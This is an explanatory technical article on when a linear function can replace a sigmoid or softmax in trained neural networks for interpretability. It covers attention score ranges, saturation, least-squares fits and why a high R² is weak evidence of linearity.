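# When a straight line can stand in for a softmax or sigmoid in a trained network

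## Sigmoid, softmax and the claim that a line can replace them

A neural network consists mostly of linear steps, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned numbers and usually adds a constant. Nonlinear functions sit between these steps, and without them the whole network would reduce to a single linear step. Two of the most common are the logistic sigmoid and the softmax. Their outputs stay between 0 and 1 and barely change with the input near those limits. In some trained networks, however, the inputs to these functions stay mostly in a region where the curve is close to straight, so a researcher can treat the function as linear. This is useful in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internals produce its outputs, because a linear calculation, unlike nonlinear ones generally, can be split into parts that add up to the result.

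### The two functions

The sigmoid takes one number and returns a number between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The input to a nonlinearity is called its pre-activation. The sigmoid is steepest at a pre-activation of 0, where its output is 0.5 and its slope is one quarter. Moving the pre-activation from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0.50 to 0.73, while moving it from 5 to 6 raises it only from 0.993 to 0.998. In that second range the sigmoid is saturated, meaning its output is so close to its limit that changing the input barely affects it.

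Sigmoids are used mainly as gates in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a memory forward. A gate multiplies a signal by the sigmoid's output, so an output near 0 blocks the signal, an output near 1 passes it almost unchanged, and an output of 0.4 passes 40% of it. A sigmoid is also often the last step of a yes-or-no classifier.

The softmax takes a list of scores s₁, …, sₙ and returns equally many positive numbers that sum to one:

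softmax(s)ᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

A language model normally ends in a softmax, which turns the scores for all the entries in its vocabulary into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* gives an example of a softmax in which the scores 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The softmaxes that a line might replace are the ones inside the network, in its attention layers. A softmax saturates when one score is so far above the rest that its output is close to one and the others are close to zero.

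Two lines of algebra connect the functions. Adding the same constant c to every score changes nothing, and a softmax over two items is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores:

e^(sᵢ + c) / Σₖ e^(sₖ + c) = e^c · e^(sᵢ) / (e^c · Σₖ e^(sₖ)) = e^(sᵢ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ)

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

Only the gaps between scores matter, then, not their size. Scores of 100 and 101 give exactly the same outputs (0.27 and 0.73) as scores of 0 and 1, and neither pair is close to saturation. With two items, the outputs depend on a single gap, so softmax can be plotted as a curve, which makes this the natural case for checking how straight the curve is.

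### Attention: scores, weights and values

Attention moves information between tokens in a transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. From each token, the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every available token and divides each product by √d, where d is the number of components in a key. The results are the attention scores. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. If three tokens have scores 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 and values v₁, v₂ and v₃, the output is 0.21v₁ + 0.69v₂ + 0.10v₃. A layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, side by side, each with its own learned matrices.

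Attention divides the dot products by √d to keep the softmax from saturating. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when keys have many components, the dot products grow large and push the softmax into regions where its slope is tiny, leaving little gradient for training. If the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With the 64 components per head that Vaswani and colleagues used, the standard deviation is 8, and the division reduces it to 1. But this calculation assumes random vectors. Training can make queries and keys larger if that lowers the loss, and the formula doesn't keep a trained network's scores close together. Each head therefore has to be measured to find out whether it works on the straight part of its softmax.

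### What linearity buys

Suppose an output is y = 3x₁ − 2x₂. Here x₁ contributes 3x₁ whatever the value of x₂, so we can read its contribution from its coefficient. If we apply a sigmoid to the sum, the contribution of x₁ also depends on x₂. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.45 when x₂ is 0, but by only about 0.002 when x₂ is −3.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed how much can be learned about a transformer once this obstacle is removed. They studied small models with only attention layers. They ran each model twice, recording all the attention weights in the first run and holding them fixed at those values in the second. With the attention weights fixed, the logits (the scores that enter the output softmax) are a linear function of the tokens. The product of layers then expands into a sum with one term for each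 path from input to output, and each path can be studied separately. For one-layer models, they could read from the learned matrices which earlier tokens raise the probability of which next tokens. But that is still a lot to read. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single such matrix has some 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues compare the resulting understanding to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression.

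Freezing also leaves the softmax itself unopened, since the attention weights enter the second run as given numbers with no account of how the scores produced them. If a line fits the softmax, that account becomes available too. Take two tokens and suppose that the first one's attention weight is 0.5 + m(s₁ − s₂) for some slope m, so that the second one's is 0.5 − m(s₁ − s₂). The output of the head is then

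0.5(v₁ + v₂) + m(s₁ − s₂)(v₁ − v₂) = 0.5(v₁ + v₂) + m(s₁v₁ − s₁v₂ − s₂v₁ + s₂v₂)

With the line, the head's output has a finite list of terms. The products s₁v₂ and s₂v₁ combine a quantity from one token with a quantity from the other, so the head can multiply, which no purely linear layer can do. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found products of this sort in a small transformer that adds modulo 113. The true sigmoid gives no such finite list, because its expansion around zero, 0.5 + x/4 − x³/48 + …, never ends. The cube of s₁ − s₂ alone adds four more terms, each of which is then multiplied by the values.

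Here "linear" describes only the step from scores to weights. In the example, the layer's output is quadratic if each score and each value depends linearly on its own token. If the query also varies, each score is a product of query and key, and the output is a polynomial of degree three. In both cases, one can still write out the polynomial and inspect it.

### Three claims, three measurements

Calling a network's attention "effectively linear" could mean that the softmax is nearly linear over the inputs it receives, that the network behaves the same with a line in place of the softmax, or that the linear formula is how the network gets its answers. These claims are easy to confuse, but each requires different evidence.

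Near-linearity is a matter of curve fitting. The researcher runs the network on many examples, records the pre-activations, and finds the best linear fit, meaning the line with the smallest mean squared error over those recorded inputs. The residual at each point is the true output minus the output of the line. Variance explained, or R², sets the residuals against the spread of the true outputs:

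R² = 1 − (mean squared residual) / (variance of the true output)

A perfect fit scores 1, and a flat line at the average output scores 0. For example, the best linear fit to the sigmoid at the pre-activations −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 is 0.5 + 0.1985x.

| Pre-activation | Sigmoid | Line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.301 | −0.033 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
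| 1 | 0.731 | 0.699 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.897 | −0.016 |

The squared residuals average 0.00053 and the variance of the sigmoid's outputs is 0.0794, so R² is 1 − 0.00053/0.0794 = 0.993, which means the line explains 99.3% of the variance. If the inputs are five times as far apart (−10, −5, 0, 5 and 10), the best line still explains 90%, but it misses the sigmoid by 0.19 at two of the five points and returns 1.10 at the last, above the sigmoid's upper limit of 1. R² depends on the inputs as well as the function, and it can be 90% even when the sigmoid is clearly saturated at most of the inputs.

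Whether the network behaves the same with the line in place depends on all the computation that follows, which R² does not measure. The substitution test replaces the nonlinearity with its fit inside the network, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures the behaviour. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) reports a similar test, which replaces one softmax layer at a chosen depth with a linear attention layer, keeps the rest of the architecture intact, and compares test losses. The replacement there is a whole layer trained to reproduce the original layer's recorded outputs (distillation), not a line fitted to the softmax alone.

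A close approximation to softmax can still lower accuracy when it replaces softmax in a trained network. *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020) describes a faster approximation to softmax attention that uses random features rather than a line, and reports that even when the approximation is tight, small errors can grow across many layers. When a pretrained transformer's weights were loaded into the approximate version, accuracy started at 0.07 and recovered after retraining for a small fraction of the original number of steps. That is a good result for an engineer who wants a faster model, but it is less help in explaining the original network. Retraining changed the parameters, so the recovery does not show that the original network could do without the exact softmax.

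A poor replacement can also leave the behaviour unchanged, because almost any replacement will do so if later layers make little use of the head's output. A substitution test therefore needs a constant baseline, which replaces the nonlinearity with its average output. If the constant does as well as the line, the test provides no evidence about linearity.

The remaining claim, about mechanism, is the hardest to pin down. Taken literally, it is false, because the network does compute exponentials. But it can sensibly mean that the network's success doesn't depend on the curvature, and that the linear formula accounts for what the network does in general, not just on the examples used for the fit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar standard. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge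 of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals.

A substitution test on familiar data does not meet that standard. The line from the table passes 1 at a pre-activation of about 2.5, and at 4 it returns 1.29, where the sigmoid returns 0.98. If the sigmoid were a two-token attention head, the second token would receive a weight of −0.29, and the head would subtract a value that the original adds. A test whose inputs all lie between −2 and 2 would miss this error. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports the same kind of gap for other simplifications, dimensionality reduction and clustering, in transformers trained on balanced parentheses and on code completion. The simplified versions tracked the original models more closely on data like the training set than on tests of systematic generalisation.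 In some cases the original generalised and the simplified version failed, but sometimes the simplified version generalised better than the original.

The way to test a proposed mechanism is therefore to check its predictions under changed conditions. *Position* (2026) proposes controlled shifts of the data that preserve the hypothesised mechanism but break the competing shortcuts, so that the two explanations predict different behaviour. Such shifts can separate models that look alike on ordinary data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied 270 models trained to classify strings of parentheses and found that some trained without regularisation learned a heuristic that they applied only to inputs unlike their training data.

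But correct predictions do not prove that an interpretation describes the model's mechanism either. The parentheses study acknowledges that an interpretation may be causally unfaithful and still retain enough traces of the underlying algorithm to predict what the model will do. A linear account of a sigmoid or softmax therefore has to be tested with interventions as well as forecasts on new inputs. The researcher uses the formula to predict what should happen when a particular score or value changes, makes that change in the original network, and checks the result.

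## Measuring the inputs the nonlinearity receives

Whether a line can replace a sigmoid or softmax depends on the inputs that function receives in the trained network, so the first step is to record them. The record should contain pre-activations, because near the function's limits large differences in input produce only small differences in output. Sigmoid outputs of 0.99 and 0.999 fall into the same bar of most histograms, but their pre-activations are 4.6 and 6.9. The difference can matter a great deal in a recurrent network, where a forget gate multiplies the stored memory by its output at every step. After 100 steps, a gate at 0.99 has kept 37% of the memory and a gate at 0.999 has kept 90%.

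### What to record

The researcher runs the unaltered network on a sample of the data that the linear approximation should cover and records the pre-activations, the values that enter the nonlinearity. The sample should include both short and long inputs. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017), for example, plots gate saturation separately for expressions of different lengths. If the approximation should also hold on unfamiliar inputs, the researcher records their pre-activations separately, since these may fall far outside the range of the original sample.

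Each gate and each attention head needs a separate record. Suppose one gate always receives −4 and another always receives 4. A line through those two points fits the pooled record with an R² of 1, although neither gate's input ever changes. The line is about seven times as steep as the sigmoid is at either point, so it would greatly overstate the effect of a small change in either input.

Even a single attention head can behave differently from one position to the next, so measurements pooled across positions can misrepresent it. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer transformer that solves a satisfiability problem. Each input is a formula of ten clauses, each containing two literals (a variable or its negation). The model predicts whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal true in every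 clause. The only head in the first layer puts most of its weight on a clause's two literals when the query comes from the second of them, but its weights are almost equal when the query comes from the colon that ends the formula.

Researchers should record attention scores directly before the softmax, after the division by √d and after the model has added any terms for position. They should leave out tokens that the head cannot attend to, because programs usually give these an enormous negative score that would dominate the average. They should then subtract each query's mean score from its scores. Otherwise, shifts that have no effect on the softmax would inflate the spread. For example, scores of 50 and 51 for one query and −20 and −19 for another have a standard deviation of 35, but after centring every score is 0.5 or −0.5. Where two tokens take nearly all the weight, as at the second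 literals, recording the difference between their scores is simpler, because each weight is then close to a sigmoid of that difference.

Attention sinks complicate this measurement in language models, because many heads put a large share of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025) reports that the first token received 46.7% of attention on average across the layers of the baseline model, and 83% in one layer. In such a head, the centred scores mostly reflect the gap between the first token and everything else. It helps to report the first token's weight separately and then centre the remaining scores among themselves. Dividing the remaining weights by their sum gives exactly the softmax of the remaining scores, so these scores show how the head distributes its remaining weight among the other tokens.

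### Summarising the record

The smallest and largest pre-activations are a poor summary because they depend on how many inputs the researcher collects. For a standard normal distribution, the largest of 1,000 draws is about 3.2 on average, and the largest of a million is about 4.9.

For attention, the extremes also emphasize tokens that receive almost no weight. *Photonic Exponential Approximation via Cascaded TFLN Microring Resonators toward Softmax* (2026), a paper on optical hardware for attention, measured scores in GPT-2 and a smaller relative, distilgpt2, on Shakespeare and *Pride and Prejudice*. Because of this problem, it reports both the raw range and an effective range, which covers only the highest-weighted tokens that together hold 99.9% of the weight. It also reports that clipping at a magnitude of 12 distorts the softmax by less than 0.1% overall. This is plausible because a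 token whose score is 12 below the top has at most e^(−12), or 0.000006, of the weight, so 127 such tokens in a window of 128 would share less than 0.08%.

The effective range is useful for computing the softmax efficiently, but it can mislead a researcher who wants to replace the softmax with a line. A line fitted only to the higher scores may give the lowest scores large negative weights, so the researcher has to include the lowest scores in the fit.

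A better summary reports the mean, the standard deviation, a histogram and the share of inputs in the flat parts of the curve. The mean shows where the inputs are centred on the curve, and the standard deviation shows how much of the curve they cover. The histogram is necessary because a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 could describe a smooth spread of inputs or two tight clusters at −4 and 4. The share in the flat parts depends on where one draws the boundary, and the usual choices for a sigmoid differ considerably.

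| Sigmoid output | Pre-activation | Slope as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 4% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.4% |

The lower half of the curve mirrors these figures. A boundary at 0.1 and 0.9 is lenient, since the sigmoid's slope there is still more than a third of its maximum. The share of outputs below 0.01 or above 0.99 is also worth reporting.

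These boundaries don't work for attention weights. With 41 tokens, uniform attention gives each token a weight of 0.024, which is well below 0.1 even though the softmax is as far from saturation as it can be. The researcher can instead report how often the largest weight exceeds 0.9 or 0.99, and express the other weights as multiples of the uniform weight.

### Gates

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) made an early record of this kind in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They studied long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), recurrent networks whose memory cells each have an input gate, a forget gate and an output gate. The networks predicted the next character in *War and Peace* or in the Linux kernel's source code. Karpathy and colleagues counted a gate as saturated when its output was below 0.1 or above 0.9, and plotted the fraction of time each gate spent in each of these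 two ranges on test text.

In a three-layer LSTM, many gates in the second and third layers were nearly binary. Several forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells kept their contents for very long periods. Gates in the first layer spent much more of their time between 0.1 and 0.9, where the pre-activations are within 2.2 of zero. That is close to the range over which a line explained 99.3% of the variance in the earlier example, so a linear approximation is most likely to work in the first layer. Karpathy and colleagues saw this difference between layers in all their models and could not explain it.

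The pattern varies with the task. *Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017) applies the same boundaries to a two-layer LSTM that classifies radio signals, and finds no first-layer forget gates saturated at the upper end. It concludes that these cells do not store information for long. This is consistent with the fact that a forget gate fixed at 0.9 would keep about a millionth of the cell's memory over the 128 samples of a signal. The measurements cover only one type of signal at one noise level, and the same gates could behave differently on others.

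Sigmoid gates have also returned in recent language models. In models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues multiplied the output of each attention head by a sigmoid gate whose pre-activation is a linear function of the current token's representation. Most gate values were close to zero, and Qiu and colleagues attributed part of the improvement in performance to this sparsity. On average, the gate reduced the attention output from 0.71 to 0.05. If it had shrunk every component equally, its value would have been 0.07, which corresponds to a pre-activation of about −2.6. This is only a rough guide because gate values differ between tokens and components, but it places the typical gate towards the flat lower end of the sigmoid. The gate also changed the inputs to the softmax, since the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

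### Attention scores

The colon in the satisfiability transformer is an unusually clear case of a softmax with a narrow range of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues derived limits on its attention weights from the model's learned matrices, without sampling formulas. In the first layer, a score is the sum of four terms, which pair the token or position at one end with the token or position at the other. The colon is always the last of 41 tokens, so they could list every score it might give to any token in any position. Let m be the lowest of these scores and M the highest. The smallest conceivable weight occurs when one token has score m and the other 40 have score M:

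e^m / (e^m + 40e^M) ≈ 0.0209

Swapping m and M gives the largest possible attention weight, about 0.0285. Uniform attention would give 1/41, or 0.0244. Solving either equation shows that M − m is about 0.16. The exponential is almost straight over such a narrow interval. For x within 0.08 of zero, e^x and 1 + x differ by at most about 0.3%. Because the limits come from the network's weights, they hold for every possible formula, which a sample of recorded scores could not guarantee.

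The narrow range also leaves little variation for a line to capture. In one test, Palumbo and colleagues replaced the first layer's output at the colon with its average over the dataset, and at the same time replaced the outputs for the clauses with standardised versions. The model's answer changed on only about 4% of formulas, so a constant might do almost as well as a line here.

In larger models, some scores are thousands of times larger. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the largest score of every head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 24 prompts. The maximum was about 4,800, and between 26 and 28 heads exceeded 100. If one token's score were 100 above every other, the softmax would be completely saturated.

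But these are raw scores, and their maximum does not give the gap. The paper attributes the high values to attention-sink heads and to the constant biases that the model adds to its queries and keys. The product of the two biases contributes to each score an amount that depends only on the distance between the tokens. If that amount is similar for all the tokens in view, much of it cancels in the softmax. Centring the scores would show how much of the 4,800 remains.

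A broader survey, *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026), covers 5,888 heads in 16 models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each head, it divides the largest squared key length by the average squared key length. The ratio was 5 or less in 99.8% of heads, so a single token rarely had a key far longer than the rest. This rules out one cause of extreme attention in most heads, but their scores could still be large, because multiplying every key by ten makes every score ten times larger without changing the ratio.

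Near-uniform and sharply focused heads can also occur in the same network. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) counted how many positions each head attended to in small language models, after multiplying the weights by a large constant to make the pattern more distinct. Most heads attended to either about one position or about 41, the average number available. Few were moderately focused, so an average over all the heads would have been misleading.

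### What widens or narrows the range

An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so doubling the matrices that produce them quadruples every score if the inputs stay the same. The range of scores is therefore very sensitive to the scale of these matrices.

At the start of training, the size of the nonlinearity's inputs depends mainly on the initial scale of the weights. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) works out the first steps of gradient descent for transformers that have only attention layers and start with all their weights at zero. The first step changes only the output matrix, and the second also changes the value matrices. The gradient for the attention scores passes through both and is zero while either is zero, so attention stays exactly uniform for two steps. After the third step, the leading terms are 3η for the output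 matrix, 3η² for the value matrices and 2η⁴ for the matrices that produce the scores, where η is the learning rate and each factor multiplies a matrix of text statistics. With η at 0.005, the factors are 0.015, 0.000075 and about 0.000000001. Small random initial weights give approximately the same result.

Im and colleagues also proved that if the highest and lowest of n scores differ by r, no weight can exceed e^r/n. For the colon in the satisfiability transformer, with a range of 0.16 and 41 tokens, this bound is 0.0286, almost exactly the maximum that Palumbo and colleagues calculated.

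Near-uniform attention early in training may mean that the scores do not yet matter. Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on simple stories until its loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. They then removed the part of each weight matrix that their theory predicts. Removing it from any one layer's score matrix raised the loss to at most 5.36, while removing it from a value matrix raised it to at least 6.19. A line would have fitted the softmax of such a model very well, but a constant might have worked equally well.

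Weight decay keeps the range small by shrinking all weights slightly at every step. With Palumbo and colleagues' settings (a learning rate of 0.001, a decay parameter of 1 and 1,000 steps), a weight that received no gradient would shrink to 37% of its initial size, and a product of two such weights to 14%. This may help explain the colon's small scores, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same head attends sharply at other positions under the same decay. Training evidently kept the weights that sharp attention required, and larger scores at the colon may not have helped.

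Longer training tends to increase attention scores. Merrill and colleagues examined 104 checkpoints of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, and found that the overall size of its weights grew with the square root of the number of training steps. If the query and key matrices both grow at that rate without changing direction, and their inputs stay the same size, the scores grow in proportion to the number of steps. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes how the largest attention score in some models grows during training, often almost linearly, and links this growth to overly peaked attention and unstable gradients.

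To measure how close the trained models were to saturation, Merrill and colleagues multiplied all the weights by 1,000 and compared each layer's output vector with the original. The cosine similarity in the final layer was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet, 0.65 for RoBERTa, and 1.00 for small models with 38 million parameters. A high similarity doesn't show that every softmax was on the flat part of its curve, because exactly tied scores stay tied however large the weights become. A head with perfectly uniform attention would also give a high similarity, even though its softmax is at the point where it is easiest to approximate with a line.

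Brief further training may hardly change the largest scores. In *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation*, fine-tuning changed the maximum score in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by at most 1%, and the largest heads grew by no more than 13–20%.

Developers also limit the scores directly. To keep training stable, the team behind Kimi K2, a large language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, introduced QK-Clip. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) describes it as a method that checks the largest score in each head after every training step and scales down the weights if that score exceeds a threshold. The K2 team used thresholds of 30 and 100. If the largest score is 400 and the threshold is 100, halving both the query and the key weights brings the score down to 100. The softmax can still easily saturate with scores capped at 30.

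The alternative is to normalise queries and keys before multiplying them. *Controlling changes to attention logits* finds that either this or careful control of the learning rate appears sufficient to limit the largest scores. QK-Clip did not prevent instability at the highest learning rate tested. Normalisation gives each query and key a length of √d, where d is the number of components, so their dot product lies between −d and d. Dividing by √d gives scores between −√d and √d, or between −8 and 8 for 64 components, unless the model learns an additional scaling factor. That prevents scores in the thousands, but a gap of 16 between two scores still makes one token's weight almost nine million times the other's.

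## Fitting a line to a sigmoid and computing the variance it explains

Once a researcher has recorded a gate's pre-activations, fitting a line to the sigmoid is ordinary least squares. The same method covers an attention head that chooses between two tokens, because its weights are a sigmoid of the gap between their scores. The line α + βx should minimise the mean squared error

E[(σ(x) − α − βx)²]

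where E stands for the average over the recorded inputs. Setting the derivatives with respect to α and β to zero gives the best slope and intercept:

β = Cov(x, σ) / Var(x)

α = E[σ] − βE[x]

The covariance is the average product of the deviation of x from its mean and the deviation of σ(x) from its mean. For the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, it is 0.397. Dividing this by the variance of the inputs, which is 2, gives the slope of 0.1985 in the earlier table.

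The residual of this line is uncorrelated with x. The variance of the sigmoid's output therefore splits into two parts, the variance of the line, β²Var(x), and the variance of the residual. R² is the line's share:

R² = β²Var(x) / Var(σ)

This is also the square of the correlation between the pre-activation and the output.

A more familiar way to linearise a function is to take its tangent. At zero the sigmoid's tangent line is 0.5 + x/4, the first two terms of the Taylor series. This line doesn't depend on which inputs the sigmoid receives. Its slope of 0.25 is also the sigmoid's steepest, so the line is too high for positive inputs and too low for negative ones. Even for the five inputs above, the best slope is about a fifth below 0.25.

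### The slope for Gaussian inputs

A pre-activation is usually a sum of many terms, so a normal (Gaussian) distribution is a reasonable first model for its values unless the histogram shows otherwise. For Gaussian inputs, the best slope is the average of the sigmoid's slopes at the inputs, a result known as Stein's lemma.

The proof takes one line of calculus. Let the inputs have mean zero and standard deviation s. Their density p satisfies p′(x) = −x p(x)/s², so

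Cov(x, σ) = ∫ x σ(x) p(x) dx = −s² ∫ σ(x) p′(x) dx = s² ∫ σ′(x) p(x) dx

The last step is integration by parts, and the boundary terms vanish because p falls to zero in both directions. Dividing by the variance s² leaves the slope, written a from here on:

a = E[σ′(x)]

Bussgang (1952), in *Crosscorrelation Functions of Amplitude-Distorted Gaussian Signals*, arrived at the same slope by studying what happens when one of two Gaussian signals passes through a distorting device such as an overloaded amplifier. He proved that the distortion, however severe, changes the cross-correlation of the two signals only by a constant factor. For signals with mean zero, this factor is the slope of the best line through the device's response.

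Demir and Björnson (2020) show in *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems* that the output of any such device is a multiple of its input plus a distortion uncorrelated with the input, and that no other multiple has this property. They also point out that the distortion is not independent of the input, which determines it completely. The same is true of the residual of a line fitted to a sigmoid. With inputs of standard deviation 1, the best line overshoots the sigmoid by 0.167 whenever the pre-activation is 3, and a later layer could use this regular error.

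### Variance explained

The variance of the output follows from a property of the sigmoid, σ′ = σ(1 − σ), which rearranges to σ² = σ − σ′. Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings*, uses it to show that

Var(σ) = E[σ](1 − E[σ]) − E[σ′]

With inputs centred on zero, E[σ] is 1/2 by symmetry, and the variance is 1/4 − a. The variance of the line is a²s², so

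R² = a²s² / (1/4 − a)

The only remaining unknown is the slope a, which has no simple closed form for the logistic sigmoid. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) lists earlier work that replaced the sigmoid with a similar curve, such as a rescaled normal distribution function. These approximations are risky here because 1/4 − a is a small difference between two larger numbers. At s = 1, Daunizeau's approximation to the variance gives 0.031 instead of 0.043. The slope it implies is only 6% too high, but using that slope in the formula gives an impossible R² of 1.54.

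Numerical integration avoids the problem and is easy to do by hand. Take s = 2. Adding up density times slope at the whole numbers gives

a ≈ 0.1995 × 0.2500 + 2 × (0.1760 × 0.1966 + 0.1210 × 0.1050 + 0.0648 × 0.0452 + 0.0270 × 0.0177 + …) = 0.1514

The first product is for x = 0, and the others count twice because x and −x contribute equally. The variance of the output is then 0.25 − 0.1514 = 0.0986, and the variance of the line is 0.1514² × 4 = 0.0917, so R² is 0.0917/0.0986 = 0.930.

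The table gives the results for five spreads. These figures and the other R² values for single functions below are new calculations from the formulas, not taken from a published source.

| Standard deviation of inputs | Best slope | R² of best line | R² of tangent line | Outputs below 0.01 or above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.984 | 0.94 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.930 | 0.54 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.878 | −0.34 | 13% |
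| 5 | 0.075 | 0.807 | −3.56 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.731 | −20.34 | 65% |

The tangent line deteriorates much faster than the best line. Moving the slope away from its best value by some amount d adds d²s² to the mean squared error. For the tangent line d is 1/4 − a, which happens to equal the variance of the output, so

R² of tangent = R² of best line − s²(1/4 − a)

At an input standard deviation of about 2.7, the best slope has fallen to 1/8 and the tangent line's R² is zero. Beyond that point, a constant output of 0.5 fits better than the tangent line. Kuang and Lin give a more extreme example, using a sine function instead of a sigmoid. The variance of the sine's tangent line at zero equals the input variance, so it can grow without limit, while the sine's own variance never exceeds one half.

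A poor fit from a gate's tangent is therefore weak evidence that no line would work. The tangent is still the right choice for finding what a very small change does at one particular input.

### Why a high R² is weak evidence

The best line's R² falls slowly as the standard deviation of the inputs grows, and it never reaches zero. At a standard deviation of 10, nearly two-thirds of the sigmoid's outputs are below 0.01 or above 0.99, yet the line still explains 73% of the variance. It still describes the gate badly. Its root-mean-square error is 0.24, it returns values outside the range from 0 to 1 for one input in five, and its slope is less than a sixth of the sigmoid's slope at zero.

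As the spread s grows further, the sigmoid looks more like a hard step from 0 to 1 at zero. Almost all of its rise then happens in a narrow region around zero, where the density is 1/(s√(2π)), so the fitted slope a approaches that value. The numerator of R² tends to 1/(2π) and the denominator to 1/4, so R² tends to 2/π, or 0.637. A line therefore still explains about 64% of the variance in this limit, even though a step has no sloping part.

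For any inputs spread symmetrically around zero, the R² of a line fitted to a hard step depends only on the shape of their distribution:

R² = (E|x|)² / E[x²]

The formula follows because the covariance of x with the step is half the mean absolute value of x, and the variance of the step is 1/4. It gives 0.637 for a normal distribution, 0.75 for a uniform one, and 0.5 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal.

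Sigmoids with uniform inputs show the same slow decline:

| Inputs uniform between | R² of best line |
|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 0.995 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.983 |
| −5 and 5 | 0.948 |
| −10 and 10 | 0.877 |
| limit for very wide ranges | 0.75 |

Stein's lemma doesn't apply to these inputs, and the best line between −10 and 10 has a slope of 0.073, while the sigmoid's average slope is 0.050. The sigmoid can still be split into a line and an uncorrelated residual. *Bussgang revisited* (2024) points out that, for signals in general, this decomposition doesn't need Gaussian inputs, provided the slope is computed from the actual input distribution. In practice the researcher computes Cov(x, σ)/Var(x) from the recorded inputs and uses the Gaussian formula only as a check.

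The step formula reaches its maximum of 1 when all inputs have the same absolute value. Inputs that take only two values, like the pooled record of gates at −4 and 4 described earlier, give R² = 1 no matter how saturated the sigmoid is.

Real gates rarely receive exactly two values, but two tight clusters have nearly the same effect. Suppose half the pre-activations are normally distributed around −6 and half around 6, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. More than 99% of the outputs are then below 0.01 or above 0.99. The best-fitting line has an R² of 0.994, higher than for a gate with Gaussian inputs of standard deviation 1, which hardly saturates. The line correctly describes the difference between open and closed, but within either cluster it overstates the effect of a change in input by a factor of about 30.

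Two simple checks help tell these cases apart. The first is to fit a line to a hard step over the same recorded inputs and report its R² next to the sigmoid's. An R² of 0.93 for the sigmoid is stronger evidence that it is nearly linear over those inputs if the step's R² is 0.64 than if it is 0.99. The second is to compare the slope of the line fitted to the sigmoid with the sigmoid's average slope over the inputs. The two slopes are equal when the inputs are Gaussian, so a large gap suggests that the inputs are clustered or otherwise non-Gaussian.

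### Gates that are nearly always closed

So far the inputs have been centred on zero, where the sigmoid curves equally in both directions. Many gates have inputs well below zero. For example, the gates that Qiu and colleagues added to attention heads had typical pre-activations of very roughly −2.6. Around such values the sigmoid bends only upwards, and a line fits it less well even when the inputs vary little.

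| Mean of inputs (standard deviation 1) | R² of best line |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.86 |
| −4 | 0.68 |
| limit for very negative means | 0.58 |

The limit has a short derivation. For very negative x the sigmoid is almost equal to e^x (at −4 the values are 0.0180 and 0.0183). The exponential is its own derivative, so by Stein's lemma the best slope is the average output, E[e^x]. The variance of e^x under a Gaussian is E[e^x]² × (e^(s²) − 1). Dividing the line's variance by this gives

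R² = s² / (e^(s²) − 1)

which is 0.58 for a standard deviation of 1. It rises to 0.88 for a standard deviation of 0.5 and collapses to 0.07 for a standard deviation of 2. A line is a poor model of a gate that is almost always shut and occasionally opens a little.

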